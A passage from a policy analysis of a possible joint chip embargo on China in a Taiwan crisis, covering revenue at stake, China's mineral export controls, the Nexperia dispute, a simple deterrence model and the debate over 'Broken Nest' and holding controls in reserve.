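| Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA | Nearly $19 billion (2025) | 29% at Applied Materials in late 2025 |
| Japan's five largest toolmakers | $9 billion (year to March 2026) | About 40% at Tokyo Electron a year earlier |

These sales come to about $105 billion, not counting South Korean memory or Japanese chips and chemicals. Samsung and SK hynix could probably sell much of their memory elsewhere while the worldwide shortage lasts, so their plants in China are a bigger worry than the loss of Chinese customers. The total also leaves out the harm to other industries. Many of the chips go into phones and computers that factories in China assemble for foreign brands such as Apple, which would have fewer products to sell.

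Chip companies fund research mainly from sales. ITIF assumes that American firms would keep spending 17.7 percent of their revenue on it, so losing $77 billion in sales would cut their research budgets by about $14 billion, or a quarter. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had earlier estimated a cut of at least $12 billion. Assuming the three American toolmakers spend an eighth of their revenue on research, losing their sales to China would cut their research budgets by another $2.4 billion.

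ITIF also assumes that the United States acts alone and that its rivals take over the $77 billion in lost American chip sales. South Korean companies would gain $21 billion and Japanese companies $12 billion. A joint embargo would rule out both gains, and a Taiwan crisis would probably rule out the $14 billion gain for Taiwanese companies. Companies in China, Europe and elsewhere would take over only about $30 billion unless they expanded. American companies would lose the same $77 billion at first, but would have a better chance of winning it back later.

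Demand for AI chips now more than makes up for toolmakers' weaker sales in China. Applied Materials' revenue rose 53 percent to $10.41 billion in its latest quarter, according to Morningstar's *Applied Materials Sales, Profit Climb on Semiconductor Demand* (2026). That increase of $3.6 billion was larger than the company's total sales to China in the same quarter a year earlier, roughly $2 billion. Tokyo Electron expects its operating profit to rise 87 percent this financial year (The Express Tribune, *Asia chip firms see strong AI demand; market jitters continue*, 2026). But much of this demand depends on Taiwan's fabs. If a crisis stopped TSMC from installing new machines, toolmakers would lose one of their best customers along with China.

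### Have existing controls hurt research?

There is little sign that U.S. export controls have reduced chip companies' research spending. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined 30 large chip companies and used their earnings calls to identify which ones the controls affected. It compared research spending in the two years before and after each set of controls. After the United States blacklisted Huawei in 2019, spending rose by about 30 percent at both affected and unaffected companies. After the October 2022 controls, it rose by 68 percent at affected companies and 27 percent at the others.

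The controls almost certainly didn't cause that faster growth. The affected companies sold AI chips and the machines to make them, so they benefited most from the AI boom. Government subsidies may also have helped. Andreas Schumacher, who wrote the study, warns against using his results to justify indiscriminate controls.

But research by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York on US export controls in all industries since 1997 found that affected suppliers lost profits, jobs and bank credit. The two results are compatible, because a booming company can lose some customers and still increase its research budget. A full embargo would put more pressure on suppliers, since it would also stop sales of the ordinary chips and older machines that the 2022 controls did not restrict.

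Controls can also help competitors in other countries. A European Commission study, *The unintended effects of U.S. export controls on the semiconductor supply chain* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), found that American chip exports fell after US controls, while exports of chipmaking equipment from the EU, Japan and Singapore rose. Japan and Singapore would be part of the four-country embargo, which would leave the EU as the main beneficiary.

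### Rare earths, gallium and germanium

China refines more than 90 percent of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals. Two of them, dysprosium and terbium, help the magnets in electric cars and missiles withstand heat. China also produces about 90 percent of the world's gallium and 60 percent of its germanium, according to CSIS's *Collateral Damage*. Both are used in specialised chips.

Since 2023 China has built up a set of export controls on these materials, much as the United States has on chips.

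| Announced | Chinese control | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium | In force |
| December 2024 | No dual-use exports to American military users | In force |
| December 2024 | Near-total ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium | In force |
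| October 2025 | Licences for five more rare earths, and for some foreign goods made with Chinese ones | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

The October 2025 rules were the most ambitious. Besides the five metals, they covered refining technology, industrial diamonds and some battery materials. They also copied the idea behind the foreign direct product rule. A Japanese company that used Chinese dysprosium in its magnets would have needed Beijing's permission to sell them to an American toolmaker, even if the dysprosium made up only 0.1 percent of the magnets' value. Chinese officials would have decided case by case whether to approve exports of rare earths for making chips at 14 nm or below.

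China suspended these rules for a year in November 2025, after Trump and Xi met in South Korea. The commerce ministry extended the suspension on 9 November 2026, just before it ran out, but by only two months while the two governments negotiated a longer trade deal, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The suspension never covered the licences from April 2025, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

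On 24 November the ministry also extended its suspension of the ban on gallium and germanium by two months (王 (2026), in *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*). Eight days earlier, Washington had issued its new rule on remote access to chips. Beijing condemned the rule but evidently didn't think it was worth ending the truce over. But because the extensions are short, China could bring back either set of controls in January without writing new rules, so it already has, in effect, the kind of plan "on the shelf" that Bromley and Freymann recommend to Washington.

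### How a shortage of cheap chips can stop a car plant

China could also withhold mature chips. CSIS puts China's share of the world's capacity to make them at about half. In Bloomberg's model it is 32 percent, probably because the two define mature chips differently. Chips made elsewhere may also pass through China for packaging and testing, as European carmakers discovered in 2025.

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, makes simple chips for airbags, lights and power systems. More than 70 percent of them go through China for assembly, testing or packaging, according to *The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination* (Tan, 2026).

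Wingtech had been on the US Entity List since December 2024. In September 2025 the affiliates rule extended the restrictions to Nexperia, because Wingtech owned more than half of it. The Dutch government took control of Nexperia at the end of that month under a Cold War emergency law. In early October the company's Chinese chief executive was suspended, and an independent administrator took over Wingtech's voting rights. The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure, but court documents show Dutch officials telling Nexperia that it might get an exemption from the US restrictions if the chief executive left.

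China then banned exports of the chips that Nexperia and its subcontractors finished there. By late October, Volkswagen and Volvo had warned that they might have to close factories, and Honda had stopped production at a plant in Mexico. China began to ease the ban on 1 November as part of the truce with Washington, but European carmakers didn't find a way around the shortage until January 2026.

Suppose a factory makes 1,000 cars a day, worth $30,000 each, and every car contains $10 worth of these chips. If the chips don't arrive, each day's missing $10,000 worth of parts holds up $30 million worth of cars. The factory can't just buy similar chips from another company, because carmakers need to test and approve replacements for safety.

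The dispute over Nexperia continues, and the company's European and Chinese operations have become more separate. The Chinese business began looking for other wafer suppliers in late 2025 and has gradually rebuilt its supply chain, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. Nexperia is suing Wingtech and three others for $2 billion in damages, accusing them of setting up a rival supply chain in China (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*). In November 2026 a Dutch court placed new restrictions on Wingtech. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

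China's ban mostly hurt European carmakers, although the dispute began with an American rule. In an embargo, China could again punish whichever partner seemed most likely to give in.

### Foreign companies and the Chinese market

China buys about 24 percent of the world's chips, so it can also retaliate by refusing to buy. In 2023 it barred operators of important infrastructure from using Micron's products, and Micron later decided to stop selling server chips in China. The same year, Intel abandoned its $5.4 billion purchase of the Israeli foundry Tower because Chinese regulators had not approved it, according to CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*.

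These threats would be much weaker in an embargo, because a company that may no longer sell chips to China has little to fear from a Chinese ban on buying them. China would do more damage by targeting other industries, or foreign companies' factories and staff in China. Its 2021 anti-sanctions law also lets Chinese companies sue firms that help carry out foreign sanctions.

Retaliation can cost far more than the measure that provoked it. *Sanctioning China in a Taiwan crisis*, a joint study by the Atlantic Council and Rhodium Group, estimates that sanctions on China's aerospace industry would directly affect at least $2.2 billion of G7 exports. If China retaliated, another $33 billion in exports of aircraft and parts could be at risk. Most of those aircraft sales are unrelated to the parts that the G7 would withhold.

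### Beijing's case against the controls

The Chinese government argues that the United States stretches the definition of national security to hold back a competitor. When the remote-access rule came out, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused Washington of abusing export controls and interfering in normal trade between China and other countries, Xinhua reports. He also called the rule "long-arm jurisdiction", Beijing's term for applying American law to foreign companies, and said it went against what the two governments had agreed.

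China filed a complaint against US chip export controls at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2022. WTO rules generally forbid export bans and require a country to treat all members equally. They make an exception for essential security interests in a war or "other emergency in international relations", and the United States maintains that each country judges those interests for itself. In a 2019 case between Ukraine and Russia, a WTO panel decided that it could review such claims. That gives China a serious argument against peacetime controls, but its argument would be much weaker against an embargo imposed after it had blockaded Taiwan. A ruling might change little, since a country that loses can block the decision by appealing to the WTO's appeals body, which has had too few members to hear cases since 2019.

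Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China, so it would call a blockade of the island an internal matter and the embargo foreign interference. In 2025 it warned that it would retaliate against any country that made a trade deal with Washington at China's expense, and it would probably give Japan, South Korea and Singapore a similar warning.

China defends its own mineral controls on national security grounds. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese government institute, told the Global Times that the controls also help prevent greater international instability (*China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026). China's objection to long-arm jurisdiction is less convincing because its own October 2025 rules would have applied Chinese law to foreign companies in much the same way.

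### Who could hold out longer?

China would probably have the advantage in the first few months. Its fabs would still have stocks of chemicals and spare parts, while some foreign carmakers could run out of magnets or simple chips within weeks. Over a year or more, the four countries' position should improve if they can find other sources of minerals. China would be trying to replace photoresist, high-bandwidth memory and advanced machines, most of which are much harder to make than refined metals.

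Stockpiles and new suppliers help each other. A company's stock lasts for:

**months of cover = stock in months of normal use ÷ (1 − share of needs met by new suppliers)**

A carmaker with two months' worth of magnets and no other supplier would run out in two months. If it had a year's supply and new suppliers met half its needs, the stock would last two years. Refined metals and magnets keep for years in proper storage, but high-end photoresist does not. The four governments could therefore prepare for Chinese retaliation much better than China could prepare for the loss of Japanese photoresist.

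New suppliers are appearing on both sides. The Australian company Lynas began refining dysprosium in Malaysia in 2025, though on a small scale. In China, nine of the ten listed toolmakers examined in *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins* (Hsiao, 2026) increased their revenue by 14 to 49 percent in the first half of 2026. Their gross margins mostly didn't improve, but Beijing would be very unlikely to let them fail during an embargo.

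It is harder to judge which side could hold out longer politically. The Atlantic Council study notes that China's state-owned banks, capital controls and foreign reserves help protect its economy. In Bloomberg's war scenario, output falls by 14.7 percent in Japan and 23 percent in South Korea, more than in China. Lifting the embargo would not restore most of that output, because the war would still block shipping and the supply of chips from Taiwan. But it might end China's mineral bans, and Japanese and South Korean companies would press their governments to make that deal.

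Washington gave way quickly in 2025, when it suspended the affiliates rule in the truce that paused China's new rare-earth controls. An American government would have much stronger reasons to stand firm over Taiwan than over a rule about company ownership, but Beijing probably concluded from the truce that mineral controls work.

The four governments could weaken that threat by buying a year's supply of the main minerals before a crisis. The markets for gallium, germanium and heavy rare earths are small, so this would cost far less than the chip sales at stake. But China decides who gets the export licences, and its officials would notice the extra orders.

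## Is an embargo better imposed now or held in reserve?

It probably makes sense to restrict some goods now and hold others in reserve. A lithography machine sold to China today could still be making chips in a war in 2030, and a later embargo would not remove it. Photoresist spoils within months, so Japan could sell it for years and still cut China off in a crisis. But most of the published debate treats chip controls as a single policy, and analysts disagree about whether using them in peacetime weakens the threat of an embargo.

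### The case for waiting

An embargo can hurt China only as far as China depends on foreign supplies. McKinney argues that every peacetime control reduces that dependence, so the more controls Washington imposes now, the smaller the shock will be if it cuts off everything in a war. (He calls the shock "directly proportional" to the number of existing controls, but his next sentence makes clear that he means the opposite.)

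Export controls reduce wartime leverage in two ways. First, a government can't cut off sales it has already banned. China has no EUV machines, for example, so refusing to sell it one during a war would change nothing. Second, controls push Chinese companies to find substitutes. A fab that can't buy an American etching machine orders one from AMEC, which improves its machines as more customers use them. Washington could undo the first effect by allowing sales again, but not the second, because AMEC would still know how to make the machines.

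The political scientists Pham and Scholten (2026) make a similar case in *The Chain of Peace*. They argue that trade deters war only when it involves goods that the attacker can neither replace nor capture, and that the volume of trade matters much less. Russia sold Europe a great deal of energy, but it found other buyers fairly easily after 2022. Chips are different because no country makes everything needed to produce them. Pham and Scholten would limit export controls to technology with direct military uses, and give each control an expiry date and clear conditions for removal.

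They admit that controls buy time, and that their conclusion assumes the risk of war is spread over many years. If the risk were greatest in the next few years, they say, a technological lead now might be worth more than leverage later. But an embargo would also hurt China most in a near-term war, because China would have had less time to find substitutes. The risk of an early war is therefore a weaker argument for new controls than they suggest.

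### The case for acting now

Controls limit what China can do today, whether or not it ever attacks Taiwan. An embargo held in reserve does nothing until a crisis, and in the meantime China can use the chips it buys to train AI models and design weapons. In *Defending Taiwan*, Freymann (2026) wants Washington to keep an economic plan ready for a crisis, but also recommends tighter export controls now to protect the American lead in AI.

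China was also trying to end its dependence long before the 2022 controls. In 2014 its government set a goal of meeting 70 percent of the country's chip demand from domestic production by 2025, according to Pottinger. By one estimate, it had earmarked $160 billion in subsidies by 2017. So unrestricted sales would not have kept China dependent forever. McKinney's argument depends only on the weaker claim that controls speed up substitution. The growth of Chinese toolmakers since 2021 fits that claim, but nobody knows how much they would have grown without the controls.

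Waiting also lets China stockpile machines and learn from them. McKinney himself notes that Chinese engineers surprised many people with what they achieved on older DUV machines. They could do that only because ASML had sold China the machines.

The worst policy may be one that keeps changing. Washington restricted chip design software in May 2025 and lifted the restriction in July. It began to allow H200 sales case by case in January 2026 but has since tightened its rules on data centres. Each new restriction gives Chinese companies another reason to replace American products, which they can stockpile in the meantime whenever a restriction is lifted. Pham and Scholten make a similar criticism.

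### Pottinger's middle course

Pottinger would let China keep buying most foreign chips, including those for phones and cars, but restrict the machines and parts it needs to make its own. Without them, Chinese fabs would struggle to replace the foreign chips. He calls this a "jet-engine strategy", apparently because China builds airliners but imports their engines. He would still try to keep chips out of supercomputers and advanced weapons.

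He wants to stop China from becoming the OPEC of chips, able to cut off everyone else's supply, but he doesn't want to cut off China's. He would therefore extend the controls on chipmaking machines from 16 nm up to 28 nm, where China is building enormous capacity. The Dutch government could begin with what he calls a "soft ban", in which ASML would serve its waiting customers in other countries first.

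This approach answers part of McKinney's objection, because it is meant to preserve China's dependence on imported chips. But toolmakers in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands would bear most of the cost. Pottinger accepts that it could slow progress across the industry, and that export controls usually delay a country's access to technology rather than deny it permanently. Chinese toolmakers have also advanced considerably since he wrote in 2023.

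Beijing could also choose to depend less on foreign chips. It already discourages companies from buying Nvidia's chips so that Huawei keeps its customers. If it also discouraged them from buying foreign phone and car chips, the allies would lose leverage even if their controls on chipmaking machines were working.

### Which goods to hold back

Whether to act now or wait depends largely on what China would still have after a cut-off. The last column of this table is a rough judgement.

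| Goods or service | What China keeps after a cut-off | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines and their parts | Machines that run for years and that engineers can copy | Restrict now |
| The best AI chips | Chips that work for years, though newer ones overtake them | Restrict now |
| Photoresist | A few months' supply | Hold in reserve |
| Phone and laptop processors | Devices already sold, but few new ones | Hold in reserve |
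| Servicing of machines in advanced fabs | Machines that gradually break down | Unclear |
| Rented computing power | No chips, but any models already trained | Unclear |

If foreign engineers keep servicing the machines in China's advanced fabs, the fabs will stay dependent on foreign help but will also keep making AI chips for Huawei. The MATCH Act would end much of this servicing in peacetime, which would reduce Chinese output sooner but give Chinese engineers years to learn to do the repairs themselves before a war.

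The allies could cut off rented computing power within hours, but a Chinese company that had rented a large cluster for three months could already have trained a model, which it would keep after the cutoff. The US government has decided that this risk outweighs the leverage it gets from being able to cut off access, at least for large customers.

### A model of the threat

A simple model shows how these policies could affect the threat that China faces:

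**expected loss from attacking = dependence × chance the allies act × damage**

Dependence is the share of China's chip supply, including the machines and materials used to make the chips, that relies on the four countries. Damage is what China would lose over several years if its entire chip supply relied on these countries and they cut it all off. To use invented numbers, if dependence is 60 percent, the chance is 50 percent and the damage is $1,000 billion, the expected loss is 0.6 × 0.5 × $1,000 billion, or $300 billion.

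The table shows where five policies might lead after five years.

| Policy | Dependence | Chance the allies act | Damage | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 50% | $1,000 billion | $300 billion |
| No new controls and no plan | 50% | 50% | $1,000 billion | $250 billion |
| Broad controls on chips and machines | 35% | 60% | $1,000 billion | $210 billion |
| Machine controls that work | 60% | 60% | $1,000 billion | $360 billion |
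| Machine controls that backfire | 40% | 60% | $1,000 billion | $240 billion |
| A public joint plan, with no new controls | 45% | 80% | $900 billion | $324 billion |

China's dependence falls even without new controls, because Beijing is already paying for substitutes, but broad controls make it fall faster. They also make joint action slightly more likely, since the governments get practice and already have the laws in place. In this example, as McKinney would expect, that gain doesn't make up for the lost dependence.

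Pottinger's policy gives the allies the strongest threat if it works and one of the weakest if it doesn't. The outcome depends on whether Chinese toolmakers can replace what the allies withhold. They have made fast progress in etching and deposition but much less in lithography and inspection, so controls on the latter two are less likely to backfire.

A public plan would reduce China's dependence and the damage an embargo could do, because Chinese companies would stockpile and look for substitutes. But it raises the chance that the allies will act from 50 percent to 80 percent. Stockpiling and substitution would therefore have to reduce dependence and damage by a combined 37.5 percent before the threat became weaker than it would be without a plan. This suggests that the four governments would gain more from convincing Beijing that they would act than from preserving all of China's dependence.

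Broad controls rank last in the model, but it measures only the threat, so they could still be the right policy if slowing China's AI industry in peacetime matters more than deterring an attack on Taiwan. The model also uses the true values of the three terms, while Chinese leaders would act on their own guesses at them.

### Would the threat deter Beijing?

Chinese leaders probably expect sanctions if they attack. CSIS's *Sunk Costs*, an essay by Gerard DiPippo and Jude Blanchette, infers this from the writings of Chinese analysts, who assume that Washington would impose sanctions. The essay distinguishes between general deterrence, which discourages an attack year after year, and immediate deterrence, which stops one during a crisis. The prospect of sanctions may help with general deterrence but is less likely to help with immediate deterrence, because Beijing would have allowed for the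 cost before the crisis began.

Eric Chan, a US Air Force strategist, told McKinney and Harris in 2022 that Chinese leaders had already "baked in" many of the economic costs of invading Taiwan. He thinks they worry more about food and fuel than about chips. Xi Jinping accepted large economic losses when he cracked down on Hong Kong and on China's technology companies. But Chan added that the expected costs are one reason China hasn't invaded yet. If so, China's dependence on foreign chips helps deter an invasion even when nobody threatens an embargo, and China would be less cautious if it no longer needed those chips.

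The threat of an embargo can fail to deter an invasion, as the threat of sanctions did with Russia. Before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Vladimir Putin's officials reportedly gave him economic forecasts worse than what later happened. He invaded anyway, probably because he expected to win before Western governments could agree on severe measures. An embargo that takes six months or more to hurt most chip factories would not frighten a leader who expected to take Taiwan in two weeks, though it would matter more to one who was thinking about the following ten years. CSIS argues that without a credible threat of military force, sanctions would do little to change Xi's mind.

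An embargo would also add less to the cost of an invasion than the war itself. In Bloomberg's war scenario, China loses 11 percent of its output, or roughly $2 trillion, in the first year. If the allies were 90 percent likely to impose an embargo after an invasion, the expected loss from it would be $540 billion over several years, using the starting values for dependence and damage. Bloomberg's figure already includes some of that loss. CSIS similarly argues that the fighting could do so much economic harm that sanctions would hardly matter.

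An embargo could add more to the cost of a quarantine than to that of any other scenario, because a quarantine alone would cause little economic damage at first. In an interview for the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Uniting America's National Powers to Prevent a War Over Taiwan*, Freymann calls a quarantine the most likely and dangerous scenario. China would tell ships to stop at a mainland port before delivering to Taiwan. Trade would continue and financial markets might stay calm, so the allies would have to start the economic crisis themselves, which makes an embargo least credible in a quarantine. If their reluctance reduced the chance of an embargo to 15 percent, China's expected loss would be only $90 billion.

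A plan written in advance would help the four governments act quickly, but it might not make them willing to act. CSIS considers it implausible that political leaders would firmly commit to a response before a crisis. They also might not recognise that China had crossed a red line until it was too late to deter China.

### Sudden or gradual separation

Bromley and Freymann reject an immediate end to all trade with China. They think it would damage the American economy and America's allies so badly that Beijing wouldn't believe the threat. They also expect that neutral countries would keep trading with China and find ways around the sanctions. They propose gradual tariffs or quotas instead, which they call "avalanche decoupling". Companies would have time to move their factories while China slowly lost the American market. In a 2026 summary, Freymann writes that nearly 100 million Chinese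 people work in export manufacturing and calls this China's real vulnerability.

Their argument doesn't rule out a sudden chip embargo, because they would use the gradual method only for less critical goods. A sudden cut also suits chips better, because Chinese companies would use any delay to stock up. CSIS warns that gradual sanctions tend to be weaker for this reason, and that Beijing might mistake early restraint for a lack of resolve.

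Beijing has more reason to believe a threat to stop chip sales than a threat to stop all trade, because stopping chip sales would cost the four countries much less. But China could respond by withholding minerals or ordinary goods. A government that planned for a narrow chip dispute might then face the wider break in trade that Bromley and Freymann want to avoid.

### Could a known plan backfire?

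If governments published their plan, Chinese companies would know what to stockpile. CSIS therefore advises governments to show that they are coordinating but keep most details private. Bromley and Freymann want Congress to prepare their plan openly and American diplomats to explain it to Xi. The two positions are partly compatible, because advance notice would do little to weaken a slow tariff plan but could greatly weaken an embargo on specific chemicals and spare parts.

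Even a leaked list might do limited harm, because Chinese fabs already know which foreign products they can't replace, and they couldn't store high-end photoresist for years even with warning. Publishing the start date would do more harm. Chinese buyers rushed to import Dutch lithography machines before the 2023 controls took effect.

A more serious danger is that China might attack sooner. Pham and Scholten discuss the political scientist Dale Copeland's theory that trade keeps the peace only while leaders expect it to continue. A country that depends heavily on imports and expects to lose them may decide to fight. Japan did something like this in 1941. The United States cut off its oil that summer, and in December Japan went to war, partly to seize the oil fields of Southeast Asia.

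A preplanned embargo differs from that case because China would keep its supplies as long as it left Taiwan alone. An embargo imposed now would look more like 1941, since China would already have lost the chips and so have less to lose by attacking. This is a strong reason to hold at least part of the embargo in reserve. The threat works only if Beijing believes that restraint will be rewarded, and four years of tightening controls have probably made that harder to believe. McKinney and Harris want Washington to combine its threats with a clear statement that it doesn't support independence for Taiwan.

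The race to build advanced AI could give China another reason to attack Taiwan sooner. *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, August 2025) warned that Chinese leaders might attack if they thought the United States was about to gain a permanent lead. American AI companies depend on chips from Taiwan, so a war would slow them down. TSMC's new factories in Arizona are unlikely to give the United States meaningful independence from Taiwan before 2030, so an attack would do the most harm to American AI if it came before then.

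Powers-Riggs and Bresnick still expect politics to matter more to Beijing than chips. They also list reasons for China to wait, including its weak economy and doubts about whether its forces are ready. AI has advanced a great deal since they wrote, so Chinese leaders may take the idea of a decisive American lead more seriously. But the best Chinese models are only a few months behind the best public American ones, which gives Beijing less reason to panic.

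### Could China use Taiwan's chip factories?

If controls keep China from making advanced chips, seizing Taiwan's factories becomes more tempting. McKinney warns that if China fails to develop its own substitutes, Beijing could come to see this as its only way to catch up. In June 2022 Chen Wenling, a well-known Chinese economist, called for China to seize TSMC.

China would find the captured factories very hard to run. Pottinger points out that they need Taiwanese workers and a daily supply of materials, software and engineering help from companies in the United States, Japan and other democracies. Yadav and Reason, in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, suggest that the lithography machines might not work properly for even a day without skilled staff. A four-country embargo would stop Japanese photoresist and American spare parts from reaching the factories. It wouldn't cover ASML,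 but the Dutch government already bans exports of EUV machines to China and would probably refuse to support stolen ones.

McKinney is less confident that an embargo's effect would last, because he thinks Chinese engineers would probably find a "good enough" solution in time. An embargo could make the factories nearly useless for the first year or two, which might be long enough to spoil any plan to profit from them quickly. It is weaker protection over ten years, because engineers could study the machines and copy some of their parts in that time.

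### "Broken Nest" and its critics

"Broken Nest", a 2021 proposal by McKinney and Harris, was meant to remove that long-term hope. Taiwan would threaten to destroy TSMC's factories if China invaded, perhaps with an automatic mechanism, and the United States would help to evacuate the engineers. Taiwan could also threaten to fire missiles at SMIC's factory in Shanghai. McKinney and Harris compare this with Sweden in the Second World War, which discouraged a German invasion partly by threatening to wreck its own iron mines. In a single sentence, they also make an early proposal for the kind of embargo discussed here, saying that "a preplanned sanctions campaign" against chip exports to China would help, led by the United States with support from South Korea and other allies.

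"Broken Nest", which proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's plants if China invaded, was the US Army War College's most downloaded paper of 2021, according to Data Center Dynamics. Elbridge Colby, whom Trump later nominated to run policy at the Pentagon, also supported the idea. He wrote in 2023 that it would be "insane" to let China take TSMC intact.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* makes three objections to such threats. China wanted Taiwan long before TSMC existed, so losing the factories wouldn't stop it. Talk of destroying them also helps Chinese propagandists, who tell the Taiwanese that Washington sees their island as disposable. Finally, the United States could make the factories useless without destroying them, by stopping American companies from supporting them.

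The National Interest adds that deterrence normally threatens something the enemy owns, while this plan threatens Taiwan's own property. Taiwan's armed forces would also need the chips. It concludes that a chip embargo would be a better threat. Yadav and Reason doubt that Taiwan would carry out the destruction, and find sabotage of a few essential machines more believable. They are also sceptical of sanctions, which they think governments would struggle to maintain.

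McKinney answers that an invasion would already have wrecked much of Taiwan and the world economy, so sparing the factories would save little. He also disputes the first objection, arguing that the prospect of losing Taiwan's chips can help deter China even if they aren't why it wants Taiwan, as long as the loss would make an attack more damaging to China.

ASML can reportedly switch off its EUV machines remotely, which would be a less violent way to carry out the same threat. McKinney prefers this in some ways, because it would disable nearly all the machines at once and nobody could trigger it by accident. But the command might have to travel through the 15 undersea cables that link Taiwan to the internet, and China could cut those first, so he recommends a satellite network that is harder to jam.

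None of these plans would deter China if its aim were to deprive the United States of chips, because a ruined or idle factory would achieve that. The main protection would be to produce more chips outside Taiwan, but the Stimson Center thinks the United States would probably take decades to match Taiwan's advantages, even with TSMC investing $165 billion in Arizona. Pham and Scholten warn that if the United States no longer needed Taiwan's factories, it might be less willing to defend the island.

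The embargo would be hardest to apply if Taiwan gave in to a quarantine without a fight. TSMC's factories would be undamaged, its engineers would still be at work, and Nvidia and Apple would still need its chips. The four governments could cut off supplies to TSMC to keep its technology from Beijing, but that would cause the chip shortage they had hoped to prevent.
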